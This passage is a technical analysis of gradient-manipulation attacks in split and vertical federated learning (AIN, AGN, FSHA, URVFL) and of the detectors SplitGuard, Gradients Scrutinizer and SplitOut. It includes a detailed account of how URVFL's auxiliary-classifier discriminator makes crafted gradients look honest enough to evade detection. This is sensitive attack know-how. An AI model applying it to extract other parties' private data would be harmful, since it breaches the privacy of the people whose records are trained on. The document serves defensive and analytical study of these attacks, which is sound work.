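Jeter and colleagues attribute AGN's lead on CIFAR-10 to the complexity of the photographs, which would require AIN to know more of them. That may be right, but the comparison cannot confirm it because the two attacks faced different bottom models. AGN also used 50,000 images, the size of the full standard CIFAR-10 training set. The discriminator's "real" examples may therefore have included the victims' own training images, although the attacker would not have known which embedding belonged to which image.

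The passive baseline in both papers comes from *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019). The attacker sends known inputs through the client's finished model and trains a decoder on the pairs of inputs and embeddings, but never changes the client's weights. AIN produced clearly better reconstructions than this baseline with the same number of known images. On CIFAR-10, the baseline's reconstructions were hardly recognisable even with 2,000 known images.

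Some of AIN's advantage comes from its decoder. Vu and colleagues and Jeter and colleagues show reconstructions from a version of AIN with a convolutional decoder, while the baseline uses dense layers. Switching AIN from a dense to a convolutional decoder substantially improved its results, so the fair test of gradient manipulation is to compare the baseline with the dense-decoder version of AIN. Neither paper tests FSHA, and that comparison would have shown what the attacker gains from its own features.

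The decibel figures also need care, because Jeter and colleagues print the formula for PSNR as 20 · log₁₀(peak / MSE), without the usual square root of the MSE. For pixels between 0 and 1, this formula gives exactly twice the standard value, so a reported 30 decibels would be 15 by the formula He and colleagues use.

### What the census accuracy counts

The census results look much stronger. With 14 of the 68 features known, AGN inferred the other 54 with 95.90% accuracy, and with 50 known it reached 99.73%. These percentages can be misleading because Jeter and colleagues converted the 68 categorical features into 396 binary ones, presumably one for each possible answer, such as "married" or "widowed". Each person would then have 68 ones and 328 zeros, so an attacker who guessed zero everywhere would match about 83% of the values without getting a single answer right.

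Neither paper states whether its accuracy counts binary values or whole answers, but the reported PSNR suggests binary values. If the generator's outputs are close to 0 or 1, their mean squared error is roughly the share of wrong values. If 95.90% of binary values are correct, the error is about 0.041, and the printed PSNR formula gives 27.7 decibels, close to the reported 27.98. If 95.90% of whole answers were correct, the PSNR would be about 37 decibels. The other AGN results fit the binary reading about as closely.

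The share of correct answers must therefore be lower than the accuracy. A wrong answer usually makes two binary values wrong, because the attacker marks the wrong option and misses the right one. The estimates in the last column use the average of 5.8 options per feature.

| Features the attacker knows | Features it must infer | Reported accuracy | Estimated share of answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
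| 50 | 18 | 99.73% | 99% |
| 46 | 22 | 99.36% | 98% |
| 38 | 30 | 99.28% | 98% |
| 30 | 38 | 98.69% | 96% |
| 22 | 46 | 97.65% | 93% |
| 14 | 54 | 95.90% | 88% |

These are still good reconstructions, far better than guessing zeros, but it is less clear how much of the information came from the victim. The attribute list on the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *US Census Data (1990)* page includes eight income variables as well as total earnings and total personal income. Several others cover military service, including which wars a person served in and for how many years. Somebody who knows that a person never served can fill in all of those without any information from the bank.

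The missing baseline is a model that predicts the private features from the attacker's own features. AGN's attacker has complete records, so it could train such a model without joining VFL. Only AGN's improvement over that model would count as a leak from the victim's embeddings. The same applies to the images, since the lower half of a digit often gives a good idea of the upper half. Yao and colleagues later found AGN's reconstructions relatively coarse in their own tests, which again included MNIST and CIFAR-10.

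Vu and colleagues conclude from the last row that limiting the attacker's own features may not be an effective defence. That is fair in absolute terms, since recovering 88% of answers would be a serious breach. But knowing fewer features did hurt the attacker. As the number of known features fell from 50 to 14, the share of wrong binary values rose about fifteenfold, from 0.27% to 4.10%. The attacker also had three times as many features left to infer.

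### Several passive parties

When there is more than one victim, the attacker decodes all their embeddings together and sends each victim the gradient for its own embeddings. Jeter and colleagues divided 40 private census features equally among one, two or four passive parties, each with a single-layer bottom model.

| Passive parties | Features each | AGN accuracy | AGN PSNR | AIN accuracy | AIN PSNR |
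|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 98.81% | 38.96 | 95.69% | 27.17 |
| 2 | 20 | 98.30% | 35.73 | 86.42% | 26.87 |
| 4 | 10 | 98.11% | 34.86 | 86.54% | 28.52 |

They argue that splitting the features could affect AIN in two ways. A single bottom model can combine all 40 features before it outputs anything. Separate models can't combine features that belong to different parties, which may make the victims' models harder to train for reconstruction. But separate models also have fewer weights, which may reduce overfitting to the known records.

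Jeter and colleagues see no clear sign that any number of parties is more vulnerable, and suggest that adding parties might not prevent the attacks. This fits AGN's results, but AIN's accuracy fell by nine points with a second party, to less than four points above the all-zeros guess. Its PSNR hardly changed and was highest with four parties, so the two measures contradict each other. By the relation between accuracy and PSNR that holds for AGN, an accuracy of about 86% should give roughly 17 decibels, but it doesn't in these two rows. AIN's result with several parties is hard to interpret until somebody repeats the experiment.

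### Why depth protects less against an active attacker

He and colleagues advised clients to keep more layers on their own side, because their passive attacks worked less well the deeper the network was split. On CIFAR-10, with an attacker that could query the model and had other images from the same distribution, the structural similarity of the reconstructions fell from 0.999 after the first convolutional layer to 0.68 after the fourth and 0.22 after the sixth. They considered anything below 0.3 unrecognisable. On MNIST, reconstruction quality fell particularly sharply at the first dense layer, which mixes the whole image together and usually has fewer outputs than inputs, so they also recommended that the client run at least one dense layer before sending anything.

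Jeter and colleagues object that this advice assumes the attacker cannot change the client's weights. An active attacker trains the extra layers for reconstruction, so they become part of its own encoder. It can also make its own networks shallower to compensate for a deeper bottom model. The extra layers also increase the client's computation.

The argument is plausible, but Jeter and colleagues did not test it by varying the depth. The best support comes from FSHA, whose final error on images barely changed when Pasquini and colleagues gave the client more layers. The MNIST results also suggest that dense layers alone do not stop AIN or AGN, since the victim's bottom model consisted of two dense layers. Semenov and colleagues had found that dense layers defeated FSHA on the same dataset. An active attacker still cannot recover every feature if the embedding is too narrow to carry them all,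 whatever gradients the victim receives. Jeter and colleagues had more success with local differential privacy, which adds random noise to the victim's data, though it made the honest model less accurate.

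## How can a victim tell crafted gradients from honest ones?

The victim can learn almost nothing from a single returned gradient, but may see a pattern in a few hundred. Honest gradients depend on the labels. In the earlier example, the honest insurer returned −2 for a customer who filed a claim and +2 for one who did not, while FSHA returned −0.27 for both. Three published detectors, SplitGuard, Gradients Scrutinizer and SplitOut, look for statistical signs that the gradients don't come from the real training task. All three require the victim to know the labels, so a split-learning client can use them but the bank, which doesn't have the labels, cannot.

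The client could run a simpler check by training a small classifier on its own embeddings to see whether they predict the labels. Erdoğan and colleagues tried this with a linear classifier and a server that trained on random labels. On MNIST, the classifier reached 92.1% accuracy after honest training and 91.5% after training on random labels. On CIFAR-10, it did slightly better after training on random labels. FSHA should be even harder to catch this way, because it needs embeddings that keep much of the information about each record, including whatever predicts the label. The client therefore has to examine the gradients.

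### SplitGuard

Under SplitGuard, the client occasionally sends a test batch with some or all of its labels randomized. An honest server computes the loss from these wrong labels, so its gradients push the client's model away from what it has learned. FSHA doesn't use the labels, so its gradients look the same as before. Erdoğan and colleagues expect an honest server's gradients from test batches to be larger than its normal ones and to point in a different direction.

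The client measures both changes on the weight gradients of its first layer. It puts those from test batches in a set F and those from normal batches in a set R, which it splits at random into R₁ and R₂. Comparing R₁ with R₂ shows how much normal gradients vary anyway. For any two sets A and B, let d(A, B) be the absolute difference between the average lengths of their vectors, and let θ(A, B) be the angle, in radians, between the sum of the vectors in A and the sum of those in B. The client then computes

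S = [θ(F, R) · d(F, R) − θ(R₁, R₂) · d(R₁, R₂)] / [d(F, R) + d(R₁, R₂) + ε]

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. S lies between −π and π, and the SplitGuard score rescales it to a value between 0 and 1:

SG = σ(αS)^β

Erdoğan and colleagues set α to 7 and β to 1. Suppose the test gradients are at an angle of 1.5 to the normal ones and differ from them by 2 in average length, while the two halves of the normal gradients are at an angle of 0.5 and differ by 0.2. Then S is (3 − 0.1)/2.2, or about 1.32, and the score is 0.9999. If the server ignores the labels, both comparisons might give an angle of 0.5 and a length difference of 0.2, so S is 0 and the score is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.9, the client needs an S of at least 0.31 to trust the server.

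The experiments used residual networks on four image datasets, including CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 100 classes). On average, one batch in ten was a test batch with entirely random labels. Erdoğan and colleagues compared several rules for turning scores into a decision. After a fixed early batch, the "Fast" rule raises an alarm at the first score below 0.9. The "Voting" rule averages the scores in groups of five and raises an alarm if most of the averages are below 0.9. Both rules caught FSHA in all 100 runs on every dataset, but they differed greatly in speed and false alarms. The table gives detection times in batches, converted from the published figures, which are shares of the first pass through the data.

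| Dataset | Accuracy of the honest model | False alarms, Fast | Average detection, Fast | False alarms, Voting | Average detection, Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7% | 1% | Batch 15 | 0% | Batch 516 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.6% | 9% | Batch 15 | 0% | Batch 516 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.2% | 20% | Batch 86 | 2% | Batch 547 |
| CIFAR-100 | 36.5% | 90% | Batch 94 | 11% | Batch 508 |

Some of the Fast detection times cannot be right. According to the same paper, SplitGuard started at batch 20 on the two MNIST-type datasets and at batch 100 on CIFAR-100, so it could not have detected an attack at batch 15 or 94. Detection still came early, but the exact figures are doubtful.

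False alarms become more common as the task gets harder, because a model that is usually wrong reacts less to wrong labels. This matters for an insurer's claims model, which may predict only slightly better than guessing the overall claim rate. Even a 2% false-alarm rate can be too high if attacks are rare. If one server in 100 is malicious and the client catches every attack, about two out of three alarms are false.

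Waiting for the more reliable Voting rule gives the attacker more time. On MNIST, the rule detects the attack after about half of the 1,000 rounds that FSHA needed for accurate reconstructions. Erdoğan and colleagues found that the images recovered by then lacked distinguishing features on the CIFAR datasets but were more accurate on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Under the Fast rule, the attacker recovered little more than noise.

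The test batches put little burden on the client. The client discards the weight updates they produce, although the server's half of the model still learns from the wrong labels. Erdoğan and colleagues found no consistent loss of accuracy after three passes through the data. A pass through CIFAR-10 took 24.2 seconds with SplitGuard and 19.7 without it. SplitGuard also caught every run in which the server averaged FSHA's loss with the honest loss.

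The client's bigger worry is that the server may notice the test batches. If the model normally has accuracy A on L classes, and the client randomises a share B of the labels, the expected accuracy on a test batch is

A_F = A(1 − B) + B(1 − A)/L

The first term of the expected-accuracy formula counts correct predictions on records whose labels the client left alone. The second counts wrong predictions that match a random label. At 98% accuracy on the ten MNIST classes, randomising 4 of 64 labels gives an expected accuracy of 91.89%, whereas randomising all 64 would give 0.2%. Honest gradients still scored close to 1 with only four random labels, so Erdoğan and colleagues argue that clients can make the test hard to detect without making it less effective.

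Fu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose*, showed that a server can recognise SplitGuard's test batches and avoid detection, so they designed a detector that sends nothing unusual. They also found that using fewer random labels can weaken SplitGuard's test. SplitGuard counts every record in a test batch as mislabelled, even those with correct labels, which dilutes the difference it measures. When the client randomised 16 of 64 labels on CelebA, some honest scores fell within the range seen under FSHA.

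### Gradients Scrutinizer

Gradients Scrutinizer only watches. It relies on the fact that, in a classifier, records with the same label tend to receive similar gradients. Liu and Lyu (2022), in *Clustering Label Inference Attack against Practical Split Learning*, explain why. Suppose the server's part of the model is a single linear layer with weights W, followed by a softmax, which turns its outputs into class probabilities. The honest gradient for an embedding is then

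g = (ŷ − y)W

where ŷ is the vector of predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Early in training on three classes, every prediction might be (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). A record from class 1 then has ŷ − y = (−⅔, ⅓, ⅓), and one from class 2 has (⅓, −⅔, ⅓). Cosine similarity, which is 1 minus the cosine distance, equals 1 for two records from the same class and −0.5 for two from different classes. Multiplying by W changes these angles, and a deeper network changes them more, but the grouping usually survives.

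For each batch, the client computes the cosine similarity of every pair of returned gradients (2,016 pairs for a batch of 64). It sorts the pairs into same-label and different-label groups, then measures the set gap, the fitting error and the overlapping ratio.

The set gap G is the average similarity of the same-label pairs minus that of the different-label pairs. It should be large in honest training and close to zero under FSHA.

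To compute the fitting error E, the client tracks the two averages across batches and fits a quadratic curve to each. E is the typical (root-mean-square) distance of the averages from their curves. Training against a discriminator is usually less stable than training a classifier, so a hijacked run should fluctuate more and have a larger E.

To compute the overlapping ratio V, the client removes the most extreme values from the two sets, then divides the length that their ranges share by the length they cover together. If one range runs from 0.2 to 0.8 and the other from 0.4 to 1, they share 0.4 out of 0.8, so V is 0.5.

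Fu and colleagues combine the measurements into one detection score. With the constants they chose, the formula is

DS = σ(6(Ĝ · Ê · V̂ − 0.8))

where Ĝ = G^0.8, Ê = −ln(9E + e⁻³) and V̂ = −ln(0.1V + e⁻¹). The client raises an alarm if the score falls below 0.49. For example, suppose same-label pairs have an average similarity of 0.8 and different-label pairs 0.3, the fitting error is 0.01 and the ranges do not overlap. The score is then 0.88. If the averages are 0.81 and 0.80, the fitting error is 0.05 and the overlapping ratio is 0.9, the score is 0.01. The gap does most of the work in this comparison. The overlap has little influence, since moving from no overlap to complete overlap lowers V̂ only from 1 to 0.76.

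Fu and colleagues set these constants on Fashion-MNIST and then tested the detector on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNet. The detector begins at the 50th batch and bases each decision on ten batches, so it can first raise an alarm at the 59th. It caught FSHA at that point on all four datasets, when the attacker had recovered almost nothing. On CIFAR-10, the attacker's reconstructions had a structural similarity of 0.09 when the alarm came, compared with 0.70 when the attack ran to the end. On MNIST, the figures were 0.02 and 0.75.

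These results are harder to interpret than SplitGuard's. Fu and colleagues report a clear separation between honest and hijacked training, but they plot the scores without counting detections and false alarms over many runs, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare with the table above. The detector became less reliable with batches of 16 records, which provide only 120 pairs, and with an MNIST dataset in which some classes were much larger than others, though they still considered it effective in both cases. Unequal classes are normal in insurance, where most customers do not file a claim.

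They also try to prove that FSHA's expected gradient is the same for every label, on the grounds that the label does not appear in its formula. This does not follow, because the formula contains the embedding, and embeddings can differ between classes. With the discriminator σ(h − 2), a class whose embeddings are all 1 receives a gradient of −0.27, and one whose embeddings are all 3 receives −0.73. The small gap under FSHA is therefore an experimental finding, and it could be larger on other data.

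An attacker can also include labels in its loss. Fu and colleagues tested four such variants and detected all of them, but Yao and colleagues later designed an attack to evade both SplitGuard and Gradients Scrutinizer.

### SplitOut

SplitOut compares the server's gradients with examples of honest ones. Before training starts, the client builds the whole network on its own computer, including a stand-in for the server's part, and trains it for one pass on a small share of its labelled data. Erdoğan and colleagues usually used 1%, which gave nine batches on MNIST and seven on CIFAR-10. The client saves the gradients from this simulation as a reference set. During the real training, it checks whether each new gradient from the server fits this set.

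The check uses the local outlier factor (LOF), a standard method for finding unusual data points. LOF compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. First choose a number of neighbours, k, and let d_k(q) be the distance from a point q to its k-th nearest neighbour. The reachability distance from p to q is

r(p, q) = max(d(p, q), d_k(q))

where d(p, q) is the ordinary distance. Taking the maximum stops tiny distances inside a dense cluster from distorting the result. (Erdoğan and colleagues print d_k(p) instead of d_k(q). With that version, the reachability distance would be d_k(p) for all k neighbours.) The local reachability density of p, LRD(p), is 1 divided by the average reachability distance from p to its k nearest neighbours. The outlier factor is then

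LOF(p) = (average LRD of p's k nearest neighbours) / LRD(p)

A value near 1 means that p is about as closely surrounded as its neighbours, and a much larger value marks an outlier.

Suppose each gradient is a single number, the honest simulation produced 0, 1, 2 and 3, and k is 2. All four reference points have a density of 1/1.5, or about 0.67. A new gradient of 2.5 has the same density, so its LOF is 1. The nearest neighbours of a gradient of 8 are 3 and 2, at reachability distances of 5 and 6. Its density is 1/5.5, or about 0.18, and its LOF is about 3.7.

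In the experiments, k was one less than the number of reference gradients. With so many neighbours, the method is hardly local, since it compares the new gradient's distance from the whole reference set with the spread of that set. This suits the pattern Erdoğan and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, where honest gradients lay close together and FSHA's were scattered widely around them, so a crafted gradient was typically closer to the honest ones than to other crafted ones.

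In SplitOut, the client raises an alarm when most of the last ten gradients are outliers. When the client used 1% of the data for its simulation, SplitOut caught FSHA in all 100 runs on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, usually at the tenth batch, the earliest it can decide. It gave no false alarms on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. On the CIFAR datasets, the false-alarm rate depended on how much data the client used for the simulation.

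| Share of data in the simulation | False alarms, CIFAR-10 | False alarms, CIFAR-100 | Average detection, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 14% | Batch 10 |
| 10% | 3% | 41% | Batch 10 |
| 25% | 0% | 14% | Batch 10 |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | Batch 11 |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | Batch 15 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | Batch 63 |

On a difficult task, the client may therefore have to train the full network on half of its data to avoid false alarms, which defeats the purpose of split learning for a client with a weak computer. A hospital or bank probably has enough computing power to do this. SplitOut also detected at least 98% of the runs in which the server returned the average of the malicious and honest losses.

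In a further test on a larger set of handwritten digits, three batches of reference gradients were enough to catch every attack without a false alarm. The reported detection time of 0.000041 of a pass through the data can't be right, because ten batches out of 3,750 are 0.0027 of a pass. The reported value matches ten divided by the 240,000 images, so the calculation probably used the number of images instead of the number of batches.

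The client does not need an exact copy of the server's network. When its simulation had four residual blocks and the real model had six, SplitOut still caught every attack, with false-alarm rates of up to 6%, but the client had to use 75% of its data. SplitOut was less reliable when the server behaved honestly for the whole first pass and attacked in the second. With a reference set from the first pass, it raised false alarms in every honest run when the client used 1% of its data, separated all the runs correctly at 50%, and missed 22% of the attacks at 100%.

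### What can a party without labels do?

*A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard versions of split learning, and in both the client starts with the labels. Liu and Lyu add a version in which two parties match their records by private set intersection and the server keeps the labels, as the bank does in VFL.

None of the three detectors works there as designed. The bank doesn't send the labels, so it can't randomise them to create SplitGuard's test batches. It can compute the similarity of every pair of gradients but can't tell which pairs share a label. SplitOut would require it to simulate honest training without the labels, the insurer's features or the top model, and perhaps without knowing what the model predicts. The detection rates above are therefore weak evidence of how safe the bank is. They also come entirely from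 image experiments. Erdoğan and colleagues argue that SplitGuard should work on any kind of data, but they did not test it on tabular data.

The bank could try several substitutes. What follows is reasoning from the published results, and none of the three detector papers tests these ideas.

The most direct substitute is to find some of the labels elsewhere. If a bank knows that the model predicts insurance claims, it may be able to identify many of the people who claimed from the insurer's payouts into their accounts. It could then run Gradients Scrutinizer on those customers and a sample of others. Suppose it knows 1,000 of 50,000 labels and each batch has 100 customers. Batches would contain, on average, two known customers and about two usable pairs, so the bank would need roughly 1,000 batches to collect as many pairs as Fu and colleagues had in one batch. FSHA could reconstruct MNIST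 in that time. Comparing gradients from different batches would be much faster, because 32 batches would provide 64 known customers and 2,016 pairs. Liu and Lyu argue that the similarity carries over from one batch to the next when the model changes slowly, but it is uncertain whether it holds over 32 batches. If the bank asked the insurer for sample labels instead, a dishonest insurer would know which customers the bank could check.

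Liu and Lyu's method suggests a way to use fewer labels. In their study, an honest-but-curious party tries to infer the other side's labels from the gradients. It rescales each gradient to length 1, then groups the gradients with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters. It uses one known record per class to match the clusters to classes. When the party held only the first layer, this method recovered 99.0% of the labels on a dataset of cats and dogs, 96.4% on cancer images and 99.9% on MNIST, but 74.5% on CIFAR-10 and 22.1% on CIFAR-100.

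The bank could run the same procedure and check whether the resulting groups of gradients match labels it already knows. It would need those labels because k-means makes gradients within a group more similar than gradients in different groups in any data, and crafted gradients may also form groups, based on the embeddings. With two equally common classes and 20 known customers, a random grouping would agree with at least 18 of the labels only about once in 2,500 attempts, even if the bank could choose which group to call "claimed". The test would be weaker if the classes were very unequal, or if FSHA's groups followed the labels because claimants have different spending habits. It would also mean inferring the insurer's private labels, which the parties' agreement may forbid.

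The bank can compute some statistics without labels. For example, it could divide the length of the summed gradient by the sum of the individual gradients' lengths. For a yes-or-no prediction with a linear top model, every honest gradient is the prediction error, p − y, multiplied by the same vector, where p is the predicted probability and y is the label. The errors are negative for claimants and positive for everyone else, and they roughly cancel once the model has learned the overall claim rate, which makes the ratio small. FSHA's logarithmic loss multiplies the discriminator's slope by −D(h), which is negative for every customer. If the discriminator is also linear, its gradients all point the same way, so they cannot cancel and the ratio is 1. In the example with −2 and +2, the ratio is 0, and with −0.27 for both customers it is 1.

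This probably wouldn't work well in practice. An honest model that starts by predicting 0.5 for everyone, when only 5% of customers claim, has a ratio of 0.9, so the bank would have to wait before judging. Deeper top models also multiply each error by a different vector. Fu and colleagues observed no negative similarities between gradients with different labels in their image networks, which suggests that the upper layers can remove the opposition that the test depends on.

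The bank could also compute the fitting error without labels by tracking the average similarity of all pairs. However, Fu and colleagues found that this measure could fail on its own when FSHA used the more stable Wasserstein loss. AIN's zero gradients would be easier to spot because the bank can see them without labels, but FSHA and AGN do not produce zero gradients.

A version of SplitOut would need a reference set from somewhere else. The bank could simulate training on a label of its own, such as loan default, and hope that honest gradients look similar across tasks. The published results give little reason to expect this, because with a 1% sample, honest gradients from the second pass looked like outliers next to those from the first, even though the task, data and labels were the same.

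## How are crafted gradients made to resemble honest ones?

SplitGuard and Gradients Scrutinizer detect FSHA because FSHA's gradients don't depend on the labels. In VFL the attacker has the labels, so it can use them to compute its gradients. URVFL, which Yao and colleagues presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in 2025, does this using a discriminator with auxiliary classifier (DAC), which predicts both the source of the embedding and the customer's class.

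### The three phases

The attack starts before VFL training does. In the pretraining phase, the insurer splits each auxiliary record into its own kind of features, a′, and the bank's kind, x′. Its bottom model turns a′ into an embedding u′, and the target encoder e turns x′ into e(x′). The decoder r takes both embeddings and estimates the bank's features. The insurer trains all three networks to lower the reconstruction loss:

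L_R = MSE(r(u′, e(x′)), x′)

FSHA's decoder had only the second embedding to work with. URVFL's decoder can also use what the insurer's own features suggest, such as a link between age and spending. After pretraining, the insurer freezes the target encoder, so the bank's model has a fixed target. (Yao and colleagues write that this phase trains the DAC too, but the procedure they list updates only the other three networks.)

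The second phase, gradient generation, begins when VFL training starts and the DAC replaces the top model. In each round, the bank sends its embeddings as usual. The insurer computes a loss from the DAC's outputs and the customers' labels, then returns its gradient with respect to the embeddings. The insurer then encodes a batch of auxiliary records and updates the DAC on both sets of embeddings. The DAC receives only the bank's part of each customer's embedding, so the insurer's features don't affect the gradients. In AGN they did, because its discriminator took whole records as input.

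In the reconstruction phase, the insurer combines its own embedding of a customer with the one the bank sends:

x̂ = r(u, f(x))

This works for customers in the training set and for anyone the bank processes later.

With several passive parties, the target encoder takes all their features as input and produces an output as long as their embeddings combined. It can therefore combine features from different parties, such as a bank's spending figures and a clinic's measurements. The victims' models may be unable to imitate it fully because each one processes only its own party's features. Yao and colleagues give this as one reason their reconstructions got worse as they added victims.

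A variant, URVFL_sync, skips the pretraining. In every round, the insurer first updates the target encoder, the decoder and its own bottom model on auxiliary records, then returns the crafted gradients, and finally updates the DAC. As in FSHA, the target keeps changing until the encoder stabilizes. Neither variant reconstructs better on every dataset.

### Two outputs for every class

The DAC comes from research on image generation. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to produce examples and a discriminator to distinguish them from real ones. In *Conditional GANs with Auxiliary Discriminative Classifier*, Hou, Cao and colleagues (2021) wanted the generator to produce images of any requested class, so they gave the discriminator a "real" and a "fake" label for each class. In URVFL, the bank's bottom model serves as the generator, so its embeddings count as fake and the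 target encoder's count as real.

For K classes, the DAC has 2K outputs, written 1⁺ to K⁺ for real and 1⁻ to K⁻ for fake. A single softmax covers all the outputs, so their probabilities add up to 1. The insurer's DAC has four outputs: real with a claim, real without one, fake with a claim, and fake without one. The DAC for MNIST has 20.

The DAC's own loss, averaged over a batch from each source, is

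L_D = −log P(y′⁺ | e(x′)) − log P(y⁻ | f(x))

where y′ is the label of the auxiliary record and y is the label of the bank's customer. The DAC does not receive the label as an input. It has to work out the class from the embedding, and the label serves only to score its answer.

The loss that the bank unknowingly trains on, again averaged over the batch, is

L_M = −log P(y⁺ | f(x))

For a customer who filed a claim, the DAC learns to output "fake, claim", while the crafted gradient pushes the bank's model towards an embedding for which the DAC would output "real, claim". The two losses use opposite labels for the embedding's source but the same label for its class.

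### A fooling term and a classification term

The probability that an embedding is real and belongs to class y can be split into two factors. Let P(+|h) be the sum of the K real outputs, which is the total probability that h came from the target encoder. Let P(y|+, h) be the share of that sum that belongs to class y. Then P(y⁺|h) = P(+|h) · P(y|+, h), and taking logarithms gives

−log P(y⁺|h) = −log P(+|h) − log P(y|+, h)

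The first term on the right is a fooling term, which falls as the embedding becomes more like the target encoder's, regardless of the label. The second is the cross-entropy of an ordinary K-class classifier, the same kind of loss an honest insurer would use. *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2017) derives the same split for a GAN whose discriminator has K real classes and one fake class. The split is exact at every stage of training.

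With two classes, the DAC's outputs (1⁺, 2⁺, 1⁻, 2⁻) for an embedding might be (0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.2). If the customer's label is 1, the loss is −log 0.2, or 1.609. The real outputs, 1⁺ and 2⁺, add up to 0.3, so the fooling term is −log 0.3, or 1.204. Class 1 has two-thirds of that sum, so the classification term is −log ⅔, or 0.405. If the label is 2, the fooling term is still 1.204, but the classification term is 1.099 and the total loss is 2.303.

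The gradients split in the same way. As in honest training, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits (the scores that go into the softmax) is the vector of outputs minus a 1 for the desired answer. For this embedding, the derivatives are:

| Part of the gradient | 1⁺ | 2⁺ | 1⁻ | 2⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling term, either label | −0.467 | −0.233 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Classification term, label 1 | −0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
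| Total, label 1 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Classification term, label 2 | 0.667 | −0.667 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, label 2 | 0.2 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

An honest two-class model that gave this customer probabilities of ⅔ and ⅓ would produce exactly the classification rows, without the zeros. Those two gradients point in opposite directions, so their cosine similarity is −1. A plain discriminator ignores the label and produces the same gradient for both labels, so the similarity is +1. In the DAC, adding the same fooling gradient for both labels raises the similarity between the two totals from −1 to about 0.04, which is still far from the +1 that exposes FSHA.

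The bank receives the gradient after it has passed back through the DAC's layers to the embedding, and never sees the logits. Opposite vectors remain opposite through those layers and identical ones remain identical, so the similarities of −1 and +1 stay the same. The 0.04 can change, depending on the DAC.

For example, suppose the embedding is a single number, h, the DAC gives the same four outputs at h = 1, and class 1 means the customer filed a claim. As h increases, let the logit for 1⁺ rise at a rate of 2, the logit for 2⁺ fall at the same rate, and the other two stay constant. The insurer then returns a gradient of −1.8 for a claimant and +2.2 for anyone else. In the earlier examples with the same embedding, the honest insurer returned −2 and +2, and FSHA returned −0.27 for both. Different rates would weaken the resemblance. If the logit for 2⁺ stayed constant and the two fake logits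 each fell at a rate of 1, the gradients would be −2.3 and −0.3.

In both versions of the example, as in honest training, the gap between the two gradients depends only on how fast the odds between the two real classes change with h. The fooling term shifts both gradients by the same amount, so it cannot remove their dependence on the label.

The attack still differs from honest training. An honest top model learns to classify the bank's embeddings, whatever form they take, so the two networks improve together. The DAC learns from the auxiliary records what a real claimant looks like, and the bank's model has to conform to that. Honest training also has no equivalent of the fooling term. Yao and colleagues found that the lengths of URVFL's gradients were distributed differently from those of honest ones, even though URVFL's gradients depended on the labels.

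### What does the loss minimise?

Yao and colleagues explain the attack's effect with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p/q) over examples drawn from p. It is zero only if the distributions are identical, and its value depends on their order. Let p(h, y) be the joint distribution of embeddings and labels in the auxiliary data, and q(h, y) the one in the training data. According to the paper, URVFL minimises KL(p‖q). This divergence becomes large when the bank's model does not produce embeddings that the target encoder does. KL(q‖p) becomes large when the bank's model produces embeddings that the target encoder rarely or never does.

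Hou and colleagues' results make it possible to check the claim. They proved that, for a fixed generator, the best possible DAC outputs

P(y⁺|h) = p(h, y) / (p(h) + q(h))
P(y⁻|h) = q(h, y) / (p(h) + q(h))

The bank's loss is the average of −log P(y⁺|h) over the training customers, who follow q. Substituting the first formula and rearranging gives

L_M = KL(q(h, y)‖p(h, y)) + H_q(y|h) − KL(q(h)‖m(h)) + log 2

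where m is the equal mixture of p and q, and H_q(y|h) is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about a customer's label that remains once the embedding is known. The divergence therefore runs in the opposite direction to the one in the paper, and it is not the only term that depends on the bank's model.

Hou and colleagues removed the extra terms by adding a second term, + log P(y⁻|h), to the generator's loss. The shared denominator then cancels, leaving exactly KL(q‖p). They call the second term indispensable, because with the first alone the generator tends to produce a few typical examples of each class rather than a variety. URVFL's loss has only the first term. In an appendix, Hou and colleagues analyse Zhou and colleagues' method, whose generator has the same one-term loss, and again find KL(q‖p) together with the conditional entropy.

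The extra entropy term rewards the bank's model for separating the classes more than the target encoder does. Suppose the target encoder maps half of the auxiliary people to embedding A and the other half to embedding B. Of those at A, 80% filed a claim, and of those at B, 20% did. The bank's model could copy this arrangement, or it could put all the claimants at A and everyone else at B.

| Measure | Exact copy | All claimants at A |
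|---|---|---|
| URVFL's loss, L_M | 1.19 | 0.92 |
| KL(training‖auxiliary), which Hou and colleagues' loss minimises | 0 | 0.22 |
| KL(auxiliary‖training), as the URVFL paper states | 0 | Infinite |

The divergence named in the paper is infinite for the second arrangement, because the auxiliary data contain people at A without a claim and the training data no longer do. Yet URVFL's loss is lower for this arrangement than for the first. If the loss had this effect in practice, it would hurt the attacker, because the more the bank's model exaggerates the difference between the classes, the less its embeddings match those the decoder was trained on.

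However, the bank's model can do this only if it has enough information about the class. It has to infer the class from its customers' features, whereas a GAN's generator is given the class to draw and so can always make the classes more distinct. To put every claimant at A, the bank's model would need some detail that predicts claims and that the target encoder has lost. If the encoder keeps everything in the bank's features that helps to predict the label, and the two populations are alike, no model can do better than an exact copy, which reaches the lower limits of both the fooling term and the classification term. With the best possible DAC, these limits are log 2 for the fooling term and, for the classification term, the uncertainty about the label that remains when all the bank's features are known.

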